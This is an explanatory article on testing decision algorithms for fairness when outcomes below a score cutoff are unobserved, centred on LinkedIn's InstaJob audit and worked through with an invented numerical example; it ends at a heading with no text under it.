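# Fairness testing when outcomes below a score cutoff are never observed

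## Scores, cutoffs and tests that compare outcomes

Fairness testing checks whether a decision system treats people from different groups alike. In outcome-based tests, an auditor compares what the selected people in each group went on to do, such as whether borrowers repaid or job seekers applied. These tests need an outcome for everyone in the comparison, but many systems produce outcomes for only some people. A lender that grants loans only above a certain credit score never learns whether the applicants below it would have repaid. A job site that sends alerts only to promising candidates has no record of how the others would have responded. If the system misjudged one group among the people it passed over, the ordinary records may not show the mistake.

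### How InstaJob chose whom to notify

LinkedIn's InstaJob is a well-documented case. It is an algorithm that alerts members of the professional network to newly posted jobs, and Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, audited it for gender bias while they worked at the company. When an employer posts a job, InstaJob gives a score to each pairing of the job with a potential candidate. The score predicts an outcome with three possible values:

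- 0 if the candidate does not apply after a notification
- α, a fraction between 0 and 1 that LinkedIn keeps secret, if the candidate applies but the recruiter pays the application no attention
- 1 if the candidate applies and the recruiter does pay attention

Suppose α is 0.2, and a candidate has a 30% chance of applying without getting attention and a 10% chance of applying and getting it. The score is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.16. InstaJob sends a notification for every pair that scores at or above a common cutoff, and for no others.

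Much of a notification's value depends on its timing. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe a similar LinkedIn feature, Instant Job Notifications, which sent a push message and an in-app alert within minutes of a job posting. In their experiment, the feature narrowed the gap in job applications between well-connected and poorly connected members. They suggest this happened because people with weak networks are less likely to hear about an opening from someone they know, and because people hold back when they see that a job already has applicants.

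The version of InstaJob in the audit was already old in 2022. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer LinkedIn system. A ranking model picks each member's top notification, and a second model chooses between a push message, a badge on the app and sending nothing, weighing likely clicks against later visits and message fatigue. The paper describes a predicted response plus a threshold as the traditional design, and it is still the easiest to reason about.

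### Treated and untreated responses

A score is the number an algorithm gives a candidate, in this case the predicted chance that the candidate will respond if treated. Candidates who score at or above the cutoff all get the treatment, which for InstaJob is the notification, and those below it do not. Few candidates have the same score, so auditors group them into narrow ranges called score bins and compare the candidates in each bin as if their scores were equal.

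Each candidate has two responses, which statisticians call potential outcomes because only one of them happens. The treated response, Y(1), is what the candidate does, or would have done, with the treatment, which here is a job alert. The untreated response, Y(0), is what the same candidate does, or would have done, without it. The records contain Y(1) for people who got an alert and Y(0) for everyone else. Y(0) need not be zero, since a member who gets no alert can still find the job through LinkedIn's search and apply. InstaJob's score predicts only Y(1). It estimates how likely someone is to apply (and to interest a recruiter) after an alert, not how much the alert increases that likelihood.

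### The notion of fairness under test

Yu and Saint-Jacques define fairness as equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, regardless of group. The opportunity is the notification rather than the application, because LinkedIn controls only the notification. A better qualified candidate is one who is more likely to produce a high value of the outcome that the algorithm predicts. If q is a candidate's underlying qualification, the algorithm is fair when any two candidates with the same q get the same score. If it scores one of them higher, it is biased against the other.

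This definition deliberately leaves out human prejudice. If recruiters overlook good applications from women, the women's outcomes get worse, and an algorithm that accurately predicts those outcomes still passes. Yu and Saint-Jacques argue that correcting the scores would not make recruiters any less biased, but that changing the product might, for instance by drawing attention to experience and away from names and photographs. That seems a reasonable way to decide who should fix what, but it means an algorithm can pass while reproducing other people's discrimination. The two researchers also set aside the question of whether the objective itself is fair.

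### Becker's outcome test

An auditor cannot observe q. A benchmark test instead compares how often each group gets selected, but the groups may differ in relevant ways that the auditor has no data on.

The way around this goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination* treated prejudice as a taste that people will give up money to satisfy. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, applied this idea to mortgages. Studies of the time compared how often minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds got loans. Becker considered this the wrong procedure and wanted to compare how the loans turned out. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants should earn more on its loans to them than on its loans to white applicants, since it "would be willing to accept marginally profitable white applicants" while turning down equally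 profitable black applicants.

That is the outcome test. It reasons backward from results to standards. Equally qualified people should do equally well on average, so if the weakest candidates to get in from group B do better than the weakest to get in from group A, group B faced a higher bar. The auditor doesn't need to know what the decision maker looked at, only what happened afterward. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, count it among the most popular empirical approaches to detecting discrimination, with uses in lending, hiring, publishing, elections and above all criminal justice. (In policing the sign flips, because a search is a burden. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, the police probably set a lower bar for searching that group.)

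### Why group averages mislead

Becker's argument has a gap. He reasons about marginal applicants, the ones a bank only just accepts, but his prediction is about all the loans the bank makes.

Yu and Saint-Jacques show the trouble with a toy example. An employer hires everyone whose true chance of doing well is at least 0.6, with no regard to group. From group O, four people clear the bar: two with a chance of 0.6, one with 0.8 and one with 1. From group X, twelve clear it: four with 0.6, five with 0.8 and three with 1. The average outcomes among the people hired are

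- group O: (2 × 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.75
- group X: (4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 1) / 12 = 0.78

The employer applied one rule to everyone, but an auditor who compared the averages would conclude that group X had to meet a higher standard. If one person in X moved from 0.6 to 1 and another from 0.8 to 1, the average for X would rise to 0.83, although the employer had changed nothing. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. People well above the cutoff affect the average, but their outcomes don't show where the cutoff is. The outcomes of people at 0.6 do, and they are equal in the two groups both before and after the change.

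Averages can also hide a real bias. In another of the paper's examples, an algorithm scores everyone in group O correctly and everyone in group X 0.2 too low, then treats those who score 0.6 or more. A member of X therefore needs a true chance of 0.8 to be treated, while a member of O needs only 0.6. The treated members of both groups happen to have an average true chance of 0.9, so comparing averages does not reveal the bias, but comparing people at the cutoff does.

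*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two hypothetical sets of traffic stops with identical statistics. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. In the first set, officers search red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The four percentages alone therefore can't show which group faces discrimination.

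Gaebler and Goel propose one of several repairs to the outcome test. Their combined test indicates discrimination against a group only if its members are selected less often and also do better once selected. They prove that this conclusion is correct whenever one group's share of the candidates steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success increases. In their example, a bank lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay, and 71% of blue borrowers repay, compared with 64% of red borrowers. The outcome test alone would wrongly indicate a double standard against the blue group. The combined test avoids this error because blue applicants also get loans more often. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applies the combined test to peer review, using only papers that scored close to the acceptance threshold.

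Yu and Saint-Jacques use a more direct test, comparing outcomes only at the margin. This is easier with an algorithm than with a loan officer, whose private standard an auditor has to infer. The algorithm's scores and cutoff are on record, and the cutoff is the same for everyone. An auditor still has to check whether the same score means the same thing in each group. If men and women who score just above the cutoff respond at different rates once notified, the single cutoff sets a different standard for each group. In the InstaJob audit, the men responded at a higher rate. Because hardly anyone scores exactly at the cutoff, the comparison uses a marginal bin, a range of scores that starts at the cutoff and extends upward.

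### A running example

An invented example can show the numbers on both sides of a cutoff. Groups A and B each have 1,000 candidates at each of six scores: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The cutoff is 0.5. For simplicity, a response means applying for the job, regardless of what the recruiter does next, and each score is its own bin.

Group A's treated response rate equals its score across the whole range. Group B's equals its score at and above the cutoff of 0.5. Below the cutoff, group B's treated response rate still equals its score in the equal case, but is higher than its score in the unequal case.

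| Score | Notified? | Group A, Y(1) rate | Group B, Y(1) rate, equal case | Group B, Y(1) rate, unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without a notification, 10% of group A and 5% of group B apply, at every score.

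At and above the cutoff, each group has 3,000 notified candidates, of whom 1,800 apply: 500 at a score of 0.5, 600 at 0.6 and 700 at 0.7. An outcome test therefore finds no difference between the groups at any of these scores, including the marginal bin at 0.5. Gaebler and Goel's combined test also finds no difference, since the groups have the same selection rate and the same success rate. Below the cutoff, 300 members of A and 150 members of B apply without an alert. All of these figures are the same in the equal and unequal cases, so no one can tell from the records which case holds.

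Yet the algorithm is fair in one case and unfair in the other. In the unequal case, the 1,000 members of B with a score of 0.4 would apply at a rate of 50% if they got the notification. Members of A with a score of 0.5 apply at the same rate, and they do get it. The algorithm treats equally qualified people differently because it underrates group B, by 10 percentage points at a score of 0.4, by 15 at 0.3 and by 20 at 0.2. If everyone below the cutoff got a notification, 900 members of A and 1,350 members of B would apply. An error confined to low scores is plausible, because a model trained mostly on notified candidates would have little data on how the rest respond. Yu and Saint-Jacques list unrepresentative training data among the sources of bias.

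Equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates is one of several notions of fairness. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) sorts the alternatives by choices such as whether to compare individuals or group averages and whether to match people on merit first. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) includes two that hiring audits use. One is the four-fifths rule, issued by US agencies in 1978, which compares groups' selection rates and sets a minimum ratio of 0.80. The algorithm in the example notifies half of each group, so its ratio is 1 even in the unequal case.

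The other measure, from Moritz Hardt and colleagues, has a confusingly similar name, "equal opportunity". It compares the share of each group's would-be responders who get the treatment. For group A that is 1,800 out of 2,700, or 67%. For group B it is also 67% in the equal case, but 1,800 out of 3,150, or 57%, in the unequal case, so this measure does distinguish the two cases. An auditor could not compute it from the records, though, because 900 of the 2,700 and 1,350 of the 3,150 never got a notification.

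## Why a cutoff leaves the responses below it unknown

Every candidate has two possible responses, and a cutoff system records only one of them. Let T be 1 for a candidate who gets the treatment and 0 for one who does not. With a strict cutoff, T is 1 when the score is at or above the cutoff and 0 when it is below. The recorded response is then

T·Y(1) + (1 − T)·Y(0)

For a notified candidate the second term is zero, which leaves Y(1). For everyone else the first term is zero, which leaves Y(0).

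| Candidates | Y(1), response with an alert | Y(0), response without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the cutoff | On record | Missing |
| Below the cutoff | Missing | On record |

A test that compares treated responses below the cutoff needs the lower left cell. Yu and Saint-Jacques acknowledge this gap in a footnote, and because of it their marginal bin does not extend below the cutoff.

The formula is simpler in lending and bail, because an applicant without a loan cannot default and a defendant in jail cannot skip a court date. Y(0) is therefore zero for everyone, and the recorded outcome is T·Y(1). *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses this form for New York bail cases. A zero in the bail data can mean either that a released defendant behaved well or that the judge never released the defendant. For job alerts, Y(0) can be nonzero,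 because people who get no alert can still apply.

### Two cases, one set of records

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Group B's treated response rate below the cutoff is not identified, because it differs between the equal and unequal cases of the running example even though everything in the records is the same.

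Each record contains a candidate's group, score, treatment and recorded response. Any given record has the same probability in both cases, because the cases differ only in B's treated response rates at scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and no record contains a treated response at those scores.

Any method that estimates B's treated response rate from these records alone has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. An answer of 0.40 is right in the equal case but 10 percentage points too low in the unequal case, and an answer of 0.45 is wrong in both. With six million members of B instead of 6,000, the auditor would know very precisely how many of them apply without an alert but still could not choose between 0.40 and 0.50.

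Even if LinkedIn gave an auditor every feature that goes into the score, the responses below the cutoff would still be unknown. Candidates with identical features get identical scores, so they fall on the same side of the cutoff, and the auditor can never match an unnotified candidate to a notified one with the same features. To infer the missing responses, the auditor needs an assumption about how responses below the cutoff relate to those above it, or a different kind of data.

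In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model and an officer disagreed, repayment records could show which decision was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan has no repayment record.

The same holds for moving a cutoff. If LinkedIn raised the cutoff in the example to 0.6, 1,000 people in each group would lose their alerts. The records would show that 500 of the 1,000 in each group had applied after getting an alert, but not how many of them would have applied anyway. If LinkedIn lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the newly notified members of B would send 400 or 500 applications, depending on which case holds.

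### Overlap

Statisticians often fill in missing outcomes using similar people whose outcomes they do have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer this way under two assumptions. The first, missing at random, means that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people who look alike in the data. The second, overlap, means that candidates of every relevant kind have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. The paper requires strict overlap, in which those chances stay at least a fixed distance from zero and one.

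A strict cutoff satisfies missing at random because the score alone determines who gets an alert. No candidate with a score of 0.4 gets one, however likely they are to respond. But there is no overlap, because the chance of an alert is zero at every score below 0.5 and one at every score of 0.5 or above.

A standard correction called inverse probability weighting fails for this reason. It counts each treated person several times to stand in for similar people who went untreated. If one in four similar people is treated, each treated person counts as four. At a score of 0.4, nobody is treated, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0.

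*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that human decisions can also leave a group with no observed outcomes. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model that predicts how they would behave if released has to extrapolate from other defendants, even if the data include everything the judge knew.

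Such an extrapolation can fail unnoticed. The three researchers altered data on referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County so that call workers had correctly screened out every case except those most likely to get an investigation. A model trained only on the investigated cases did poorly on the screened-out ones, and testing it on investigated cases did not reveal this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts. If call workers always screen out a certain kind of case, the researchers label those cases harmless in the training data. That may be reasonable when the experts know their field, but in a fairness audit it would mean assuming that the decisions being audited were correct. Everyone below InstaJob's cutoff would count as a non-responder only because InstaJob had passed them over. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may also decide consistently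 because they share biases.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the general situation. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. In the paper's main example, bail, only defendants released by a judge have a record of whether they came back to court. The same five researchers faced the problem again in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which examines whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias, and arises when only some patients get the test that would confirm a diagnosis.

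Human decisions often provide some of the overlap that a strict cutoff lacks. One judge may release a defendant whom another would have detained, and researchers have used such disagreements to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. But the assumption that outcomes are missing at random becomes doubtful, because the judge may know things that are not in the data, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". The people being assessed may also have private information. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of loan applicants, who decide for themselves whether to accept the terms offered.

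Hidden information can even reverse a pattern. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that takes an invasive test to confirm. The ECG can look normal in some forms of the syndrome, but doctors may still order the test because of symptoms or blood results, which the model does not have.

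The testing rules in the paper's simulation show how this misleads. Suppose that 10% of patients have an invisible form of the disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Out of 1,000 patients with the most normal ECGs, doctors test about 82 of the 100 who have the invisible form and about 122 of the other 900, so 40% of the tested patients have it. Among patients with the most alarming ECGs, doctors test nine in ten whether or not they have the invisible form, so 10% of the tested patients have it. Counting both the visible and invisible forms, 43% of tested patients with the most normal ECGs have the disease, compared with 42% of those with the most alarming ECGs. Among untested patients, the true rates are 7% and 42%.

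Results on real patients fit that pattern. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on tested patients to predict who would later have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who had the procedure above one who did not in 74% to 77% of pairs. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who had a major heart complication within 30 days above one who did not in only 38% to 48% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Nobody knows which untested patients had the disease, so the complications serve as a stand-in, and this change of outcome may account for part of the drop.

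A strict cutoff on a recorded score avoids this distortion of the treated group because it treats everyone in a score bin alike. The notified candidates at 0.5 are all the candidates at 0.5, but their responses don't show how the candidates at 0.4, who were not notified, would have responded.

In some systems, the cutoff varies from user to user. LinkedIn's People You May Know ranks possible connections for a member, and Yu and Saint-Jacques count a suggestion as treated only if it appears on the member's screen. Some members scroll further than others, so suggestions with similar scores are seen by some members and not by others. This overlap makes it possible to compare seen and unseen suggestions with similar scores, but members who scroll further may also be more eager to connect, which could bias the comparison.

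### Why untreated behavior is a poor substitute

The applications that candidates below the cutoff sent without an alert don't show how those candidates would have responded to one. In the running example, an auditor who used the rates of these applications (10% for group A and 5% for group B) in an outcome test would conclude that B responds at half the rate of A at equal scores and that the algorithm overrates B.

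That conclusion is wrong in both cases. In the equal case, the groups would respond to an alert at the same rate. In the unequal case, the algorithm underrates B, so an engineer who lowered B's scores because of the audit would make the bias worse.

The mistake is to check a prediction of Y(1) against Y(0). The two need not move together. Someone who searches for jobs every day will probably find the posting with or without an alert. Someone who seldom looks, but would jump at the right job, has a low Y(0) and a high Y(1). If group B has weaker networks, like the members whom Instant Job Notifications helped to catch up, that alone could explain its 5%. (The difference between Y(1) and Y(0) does matter when fairness concerns who benefits from the treatment.)

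### Which fairness measures need the missing responses

Fairness measures differ in how much of this missing information they need. For the running example, the common ones come out as follows.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Needs treated responses below the cutoff? | Group A | Group B, equal case | Group B, unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of candidates who get an alert | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
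| Precision | Share of notified candidates who apply | No | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration at 0.5 | Treated response rate at a score of 0.5 | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration at 0.4 | Treated response rate at a score of 0.4 | Yes | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| True positive rate | Share of would-be responders who get an alert | Yes | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| False positive rate | Share of would-be non-responders who get an alert | Yes | 36% | 36% | 42% |
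| Accuracy | Share of candidates who would respond and get an alert, or would not respond and get none | Yes | 65% | 65% | 57.5% |

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) leaves selection rates out of its analysis because they involve no responses. Precision uses only the responses of treated candidates. Both measures are easy to compute, but neither distinguishes the equal case from the unequal one. Yu and Saint-Jacques also reject precision, along with other group averages, because of infra-marginality.

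An algorithm is calibrated if candidates with a given score respond at the rate the score predicts. Calibration is close to the notion of fairness that the two researchers started from, because a score that is calibrated within each group means the same thing in each group. An auditor can check calibration in each score bin above the cutoff. If the algorithm is calibrated at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, whether it is calibrated over the whole range depends on the bins below the cutoff, which have no treated responses.

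Moritz Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" requires the true positive rate to be equal across groups, and equalized odds requires the false positive rate to be equal as well. The numerator of group B's true positive rate is recorded as 1,800, but the denominator is uncertain. It is 2,700 in the equal case and 3,150 in the unequal case.

Arnold and colleagues measure discrimination by a bail algorithm using data that judges produced. This requires two missing numbers for each race, which they estimate from differences between judges. When the audited decisions themselves produced the data, as with InstaJob, only one number per group is missing, the share of all its members who would respond if treated. For B that share is 45% in the equal case and 52.5% in the unequal case. With that number, an auditor could work out the true positive rate, the false positive rate and accuracy.

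Dropping the people with missing responses only hides the problem. Among notified candidates, every responder was notified, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap in this measure among accepted people is always zero, however unfair the system is. A zero gap in accuracy among accepted people also does not guarantee a zero gap in the whole population.

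Counting the recorded applications of unnotified candidates as responses also misleads. Group A then has 2,100 responders, of whom 1,800 (86%) got an alert, and Group B has 1,950, of whom 1,800 (92%) got one. The system seems to favor B, but B's true rate is either the same as A's or 10 points lower.

An auditor could also use predictions in place of the missing responses. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated response rate then equals the share of its members who went untreated times the average prediction error among them. Suppose the auditor uses InstaJob's own scores. In the unequal case, half of B went untreated and the scores are on average 15 points too low for that half, so the estimate for the whole group is 7.5 points too low. The estimate is 45%, the same as group A's, and the auditor misses the bias because the predictions come from the biased scores.

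True positive rates are much easier to measure when outcomes can be observed regardless of what the system does. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Evaluators could count the misses because doctors can diagnose sepsis without an alert.

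Even with complete data, equalized odds would not settle whether InstaJob is fair in Yu and Saint-Jacques's sense because, they argue, it confuses biased scores with differences in how qualified the groups are. In the equal case, every score is correct. If the 1,000 members of B who scored 0.2 are removed, B has 2,500 would-be responders instead of 2,700, and its true positive rate rises to 72%, while A's stays at 67%. The rates now differ, although the algorithm still gives equally qualified people equal scores.

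### What the untreated records can support

An auditor can still learn something from candidates below the cutoff. Their number gives the selection rate. Their scores show how many people in each group a lower cutoff would reach (in the example, 1,000 from each at 0.4). If B had many more members just below the cutoff than A, an error in that range would deny alerts to more people in B. The untreated applications, 300 from A and 150 from B, show that A finds more of these jobs unaided. The counts of treated and untreated candidates also give wide bounds on the true positive rate.

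Auditors outside a company often have less than this. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) examined the ranked lists recruiters get when they search LinkedIn for candidates. They worked without LinkedIn's permission, using a $170-a-month subscription. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 different searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the result matched their own label for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked by hand.

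For searches tailored to specific job postings, the researchers compared women's share of the top results with their share of everyone the search returned. In nearly every search, women were under-represented on the first page of 25 results, but the gap had mostly closed by rank 100. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about 7 percentage points.

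These are measures of exposure, meaning who appears where a recruiter is likely to look. The researchers had no access to LinkedIn's relevance scores and no data on whom recruiters hired. When someone disappeared from a list, they could not tell whether that person had found a job or the ranking had changed. Their audit therefore cannot show whether women ranked lower than equally qualified men.

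An audit can test what LinkedIn has said about representation using only the rankings and inferred genders. In 2019 the company reported that a re-ranking step had raised the worst-off group's average share of the top 100 from about 77% of its target to 99%. Behzad and colleagues ran such an audit and found a shortfall significantly larger than the remaining 1% on each of the first four pages.

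## Testing the score bin just above the cutoff

Yu and Saint-Jacques had InstaJob's scores and the responses of everyone it notified, data that outside auditors of LinkedIn lack. They could therefore apply Becker's outcome test at the margin, to the people whose scores were just high enough for a notification.

### The InstaJob audit

Yu and Saint-Jacques sorted the notified candidate–job pairs by score and divided them into ten equally large groups, or deciles. The lowest decile starts at the cutoff and served as the marginal bin. Within it they estimated this equation:

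outcome = a + b₁ × male + b₂ × unknown + c × score + error

"Male" is 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, and "unknown" is 1 for members whose gender LinkedIn does not know. Women are the baseline, so b₁ is the average difference in outcome between men and women with the same score. If the score is equally accurate for both, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means men did better than women with the same score, so the algorithm underpredicted men's outcomes relative to women's.

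The bin stops at the cutoff because people below it have no treated responses. In the running example, suppose an auditor widened the marginal bin to include candidates at 0.4. Half the people in the bin would have received no alert. Group A's recorded response rate would be 30% and group B's 27.5% in both the equal and unequal cases. The gap would come entirely from the applications that people at 0.4 sent without an alert.

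A footnote adds a check that the marginal bin has the lowest average outcome of all the bins above the cutoff. If a higher-scoring bin does worse, outcomes don't rise with scores, and the algorithm is failing to pick the best candidates, regardless of gender.

The audit found that men did better than women with similar scores, both in the marginal decile and above it. A single cutoff therefore held men to a higher standard. LinkedIn removed the values from the vertical axis of the outcome chart and withheld how many notifications each gender would gain or lose if the scores were corrected, so outsiders know the direction of the bias but not its size.

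### How wide to make the bin

Any bin wide enough to hold a useful number of people brings back a small version of infra-marginality. Suppose that a marginal bin covers scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and that the score is accurate for everyone. Group A has 800 candidates at 0.5 and 200 at 0.6, while group B has 200 at 0.5 and 800 at 0.6. The average response rates are

- group A: (800 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.52
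- group B: (200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.58

An auditor who compared these averages would conclude that B had to meet a higher standard, although both groups respond at 50% at a score of 0.5 and at 60% at a score of 0.6. The score term in the equation accounts for B's higher scores, so the group coefficient falls to zero. A straight line can't fully account for them if response rates curve sharply within the bin, but Yu and Saint-Jacques note that an auditor could use a more flexible form.

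A narrow bin needs less correction but contains fewer people. With 1,000 candidates per group who respond at about 50%, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 6 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability takes four times as many people, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 39,000 per group.

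Widening the bin doesn't always help. In the running example, a bin that covers both 0.5 and 0.6 has 2,000 people per group, enough to detect a gap as small as about 4.4 points. But suppose the real gap is 6 points at 0.5 and zero at 0.6. The average gap in the wider bin is then 3 points, and the chance of detecting it is just under half, compared with about 76% for detecting the 6-point gap using the 0.5 bin alone.

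These calculations also treat every response as independent, which is doubtful for InstaJob because it scores pairs of members and jobs, so one keen member may appear in the data many times. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for such data. Its estimator first averages each user's responses, giving more weight to those with scores close to the one under test, and then averages across users, so that heavy users don't dominate. The margin of error depends on the number of users rather than the number of records. In the extreme case where each member gets ten notifications and responds to all or none of them, 1,000 notifications contain only 100 independent responses, and the smallest detectable gap is about 20 points instead of 6. DiCiccio and colleagues found that a test can give significantly different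 results depending on whether it allows for repeat users.

### People You May Know

InstaJob has one margin because it makes one yes-or-no decision. People You May Know produces a ranked list, and any change in score can move a candidate up or down. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore treated every score as a margin. They divided the range of scores the groups share into deciles, estimated a similar equation in each, and counted a gap in any decile as bias.

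Testing ten deciles raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, a perfectly fair ranking has a 40% chance of failing at least one. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest a standard correction that divides the error rate by the number of tests, which makes each test harder to fail.

The bias ran in the opposite direction from InstaJob's. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the algorithm had underrated women. The outcome combines sending an invitation, accepting it and later interactions, using a secret formula. To measure the effect, the two researchers re-ranked candidates by their corrected scores and calculated how far each group's average position moved. They report that men moved up and women down, but correcting an underrating of women should do the reverse. They also call the result consistent with women having been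 under-scored, so the two directions are probably swapped by mistake. LinkedIn withheld the sizes of the moves, which might have cleared this up.

Even a test at every score is missing some outcomes, because suggestions that viewers never scrolled to have none. The audit excluded those suggestions and averaged positions over only as many candidates as the viewer had seen. If the algorithm underrated someone so badly that no viewer ever scrolled to them, that person would not affect the result.

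### Two steps below the cutoff

The InstaJob audit tests only notified candidates, but Yu and Saint-Jacques draw two conclusions about people who got no notification.

They infer that some of the men InstaJob passed over were better qualified than some of the women it notified. Suppose the cutoff is 0.50, and 54% of men and 50% of women with that score respond to an alert. Men at 0.49 got no alert, but about 53% of them would probably have responded, still more than the women at 0.50. The inference requires enough candidates at closely spaced scores, including some men just below the cutoff, and no sudden drop in men's response rate there. The gap between men and women must also persist at the very bottom of the marginal decile, since the estimate comes from the decile as a whole. These assumptions are mild. LinkedIn chose where to put the cutoff, and there is no obvious reason why men's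 readiness to apply should change there.

Estimating how much the bias reduced LinkedIn's total outcome also requires predictions for pairs below the cutoff. The two researchers asked what would have happened if InstaJob had sent the same number of alerts for each job but had chosen the recipients by corrected scores. They predicted an outcome for every scored pair, using the equation from the pair's own decile above the cutoff and the equation from the marginal decile, the closest available, below it. They then gave each job's alerts to the candidates with the highest predictions. In this simulation, men and members of unknown gender gained alerts, women lost some, and the total outcome rose by almost 1%.

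InstaJob had already notified everyone above the cutoff, so all of that gain comes from new recipients below it, whose responses nobody observed. The calculation assumes that the marginal decile's equation, including its gender gap and slope, also holds below the cutoff.

The risk of this extrapolation depends on how far below the cutoff the new recipients score. With a 4-point gap and similar numbers of men and women near the cutoff, the correction would amount to a cutoff of about 0.48 for men and 0.52 for women. Few people would object to extrapolating by 0.02, but the same equation would be much less trustworthy at a score of 0.2. In the unequal case of the running example, group B has no gap in the marginal bin, so the method would find nothing to correct, even though its scores below the cutoff are 10 to 20 points too low.

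A gain of 1% can come from redirecting many notifications. In the running example, 6,000 notifications lead to 3,600 applications. If LinkedIn redirected 600 of the notifications to people who were 4 percentage points more likely to apply, it would get 24 more applications, an increase of 0.7%. The bias therefore has little effect on the company, even though it sends one notification in ten to the wrong person. The gain is small because the people who trade places are all close to the cutoff, where responses are rarest and the differences are small.

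### What a pass and a fail establish

In the unequal case, both groups respond at 50% in the marginal bin, so the algorithm passes the test. This is evidence that the cutoff sets the same standard for both groups among candidates who just reach it. To conclude that InstaJob hasn't wrongly rejected anyone, an auditor also needs to know that response rates in each group keep falling as scores fall. Every bin below the cutoff would then have a lower response rate than the marginal bin.

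The unequal case breaks that condition, because members of B would respond at 50% at a score of 0.4 as well as at 0.5. The error harms the 1,000 people at 0.4. Those at 0.3 and 0.2 are underrated by even more, but they would respond at 45% and 40%, below the standard for both groups, so for now the error doesn't harm them. If LinkedIn lowered the cutoff to 0.4, the marginal test would compare 40% for A with 50% for B, and the same algorithm would fail it.

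A pass can also mean that the test had too little data. With 1,000 people per group, an auditor would miss a real gap of 4 points more than half the time. Another possible reason for a pass is that the groups share almost no scores. DiCiccio and colleagues describe a lending algorithm that always scores men below 0.5 and women at 0.5 or above. Men and women never have the same score, so the test can't compare them, and the algorithm passes however wrong its scores are. To rule this out, DiCiccio and colleagues add the condition that a group with lower scores must not have better outcomes.

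A statistically significant gap in a well-chosen bin is strong evidence that equal scores don't mean equal chances at the cutoff. But the gap only shows how the algorithm rates one group relative to the other. If men and women with scores of 0.5 responded at 45% and 41%, the algorithm would be overrating both, and women more. The gap also doesn't show its cause, which Yu and Saint-Jacques did not try to find. They do cite evidence that women hold back from applying more than similarly qualified men do. If that accounts for part of the InstaJob gap, correcting the scores moves alerts away from people who were already hesitant, though the result is still fair under their definition.

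### The dispute over marginal outcomes

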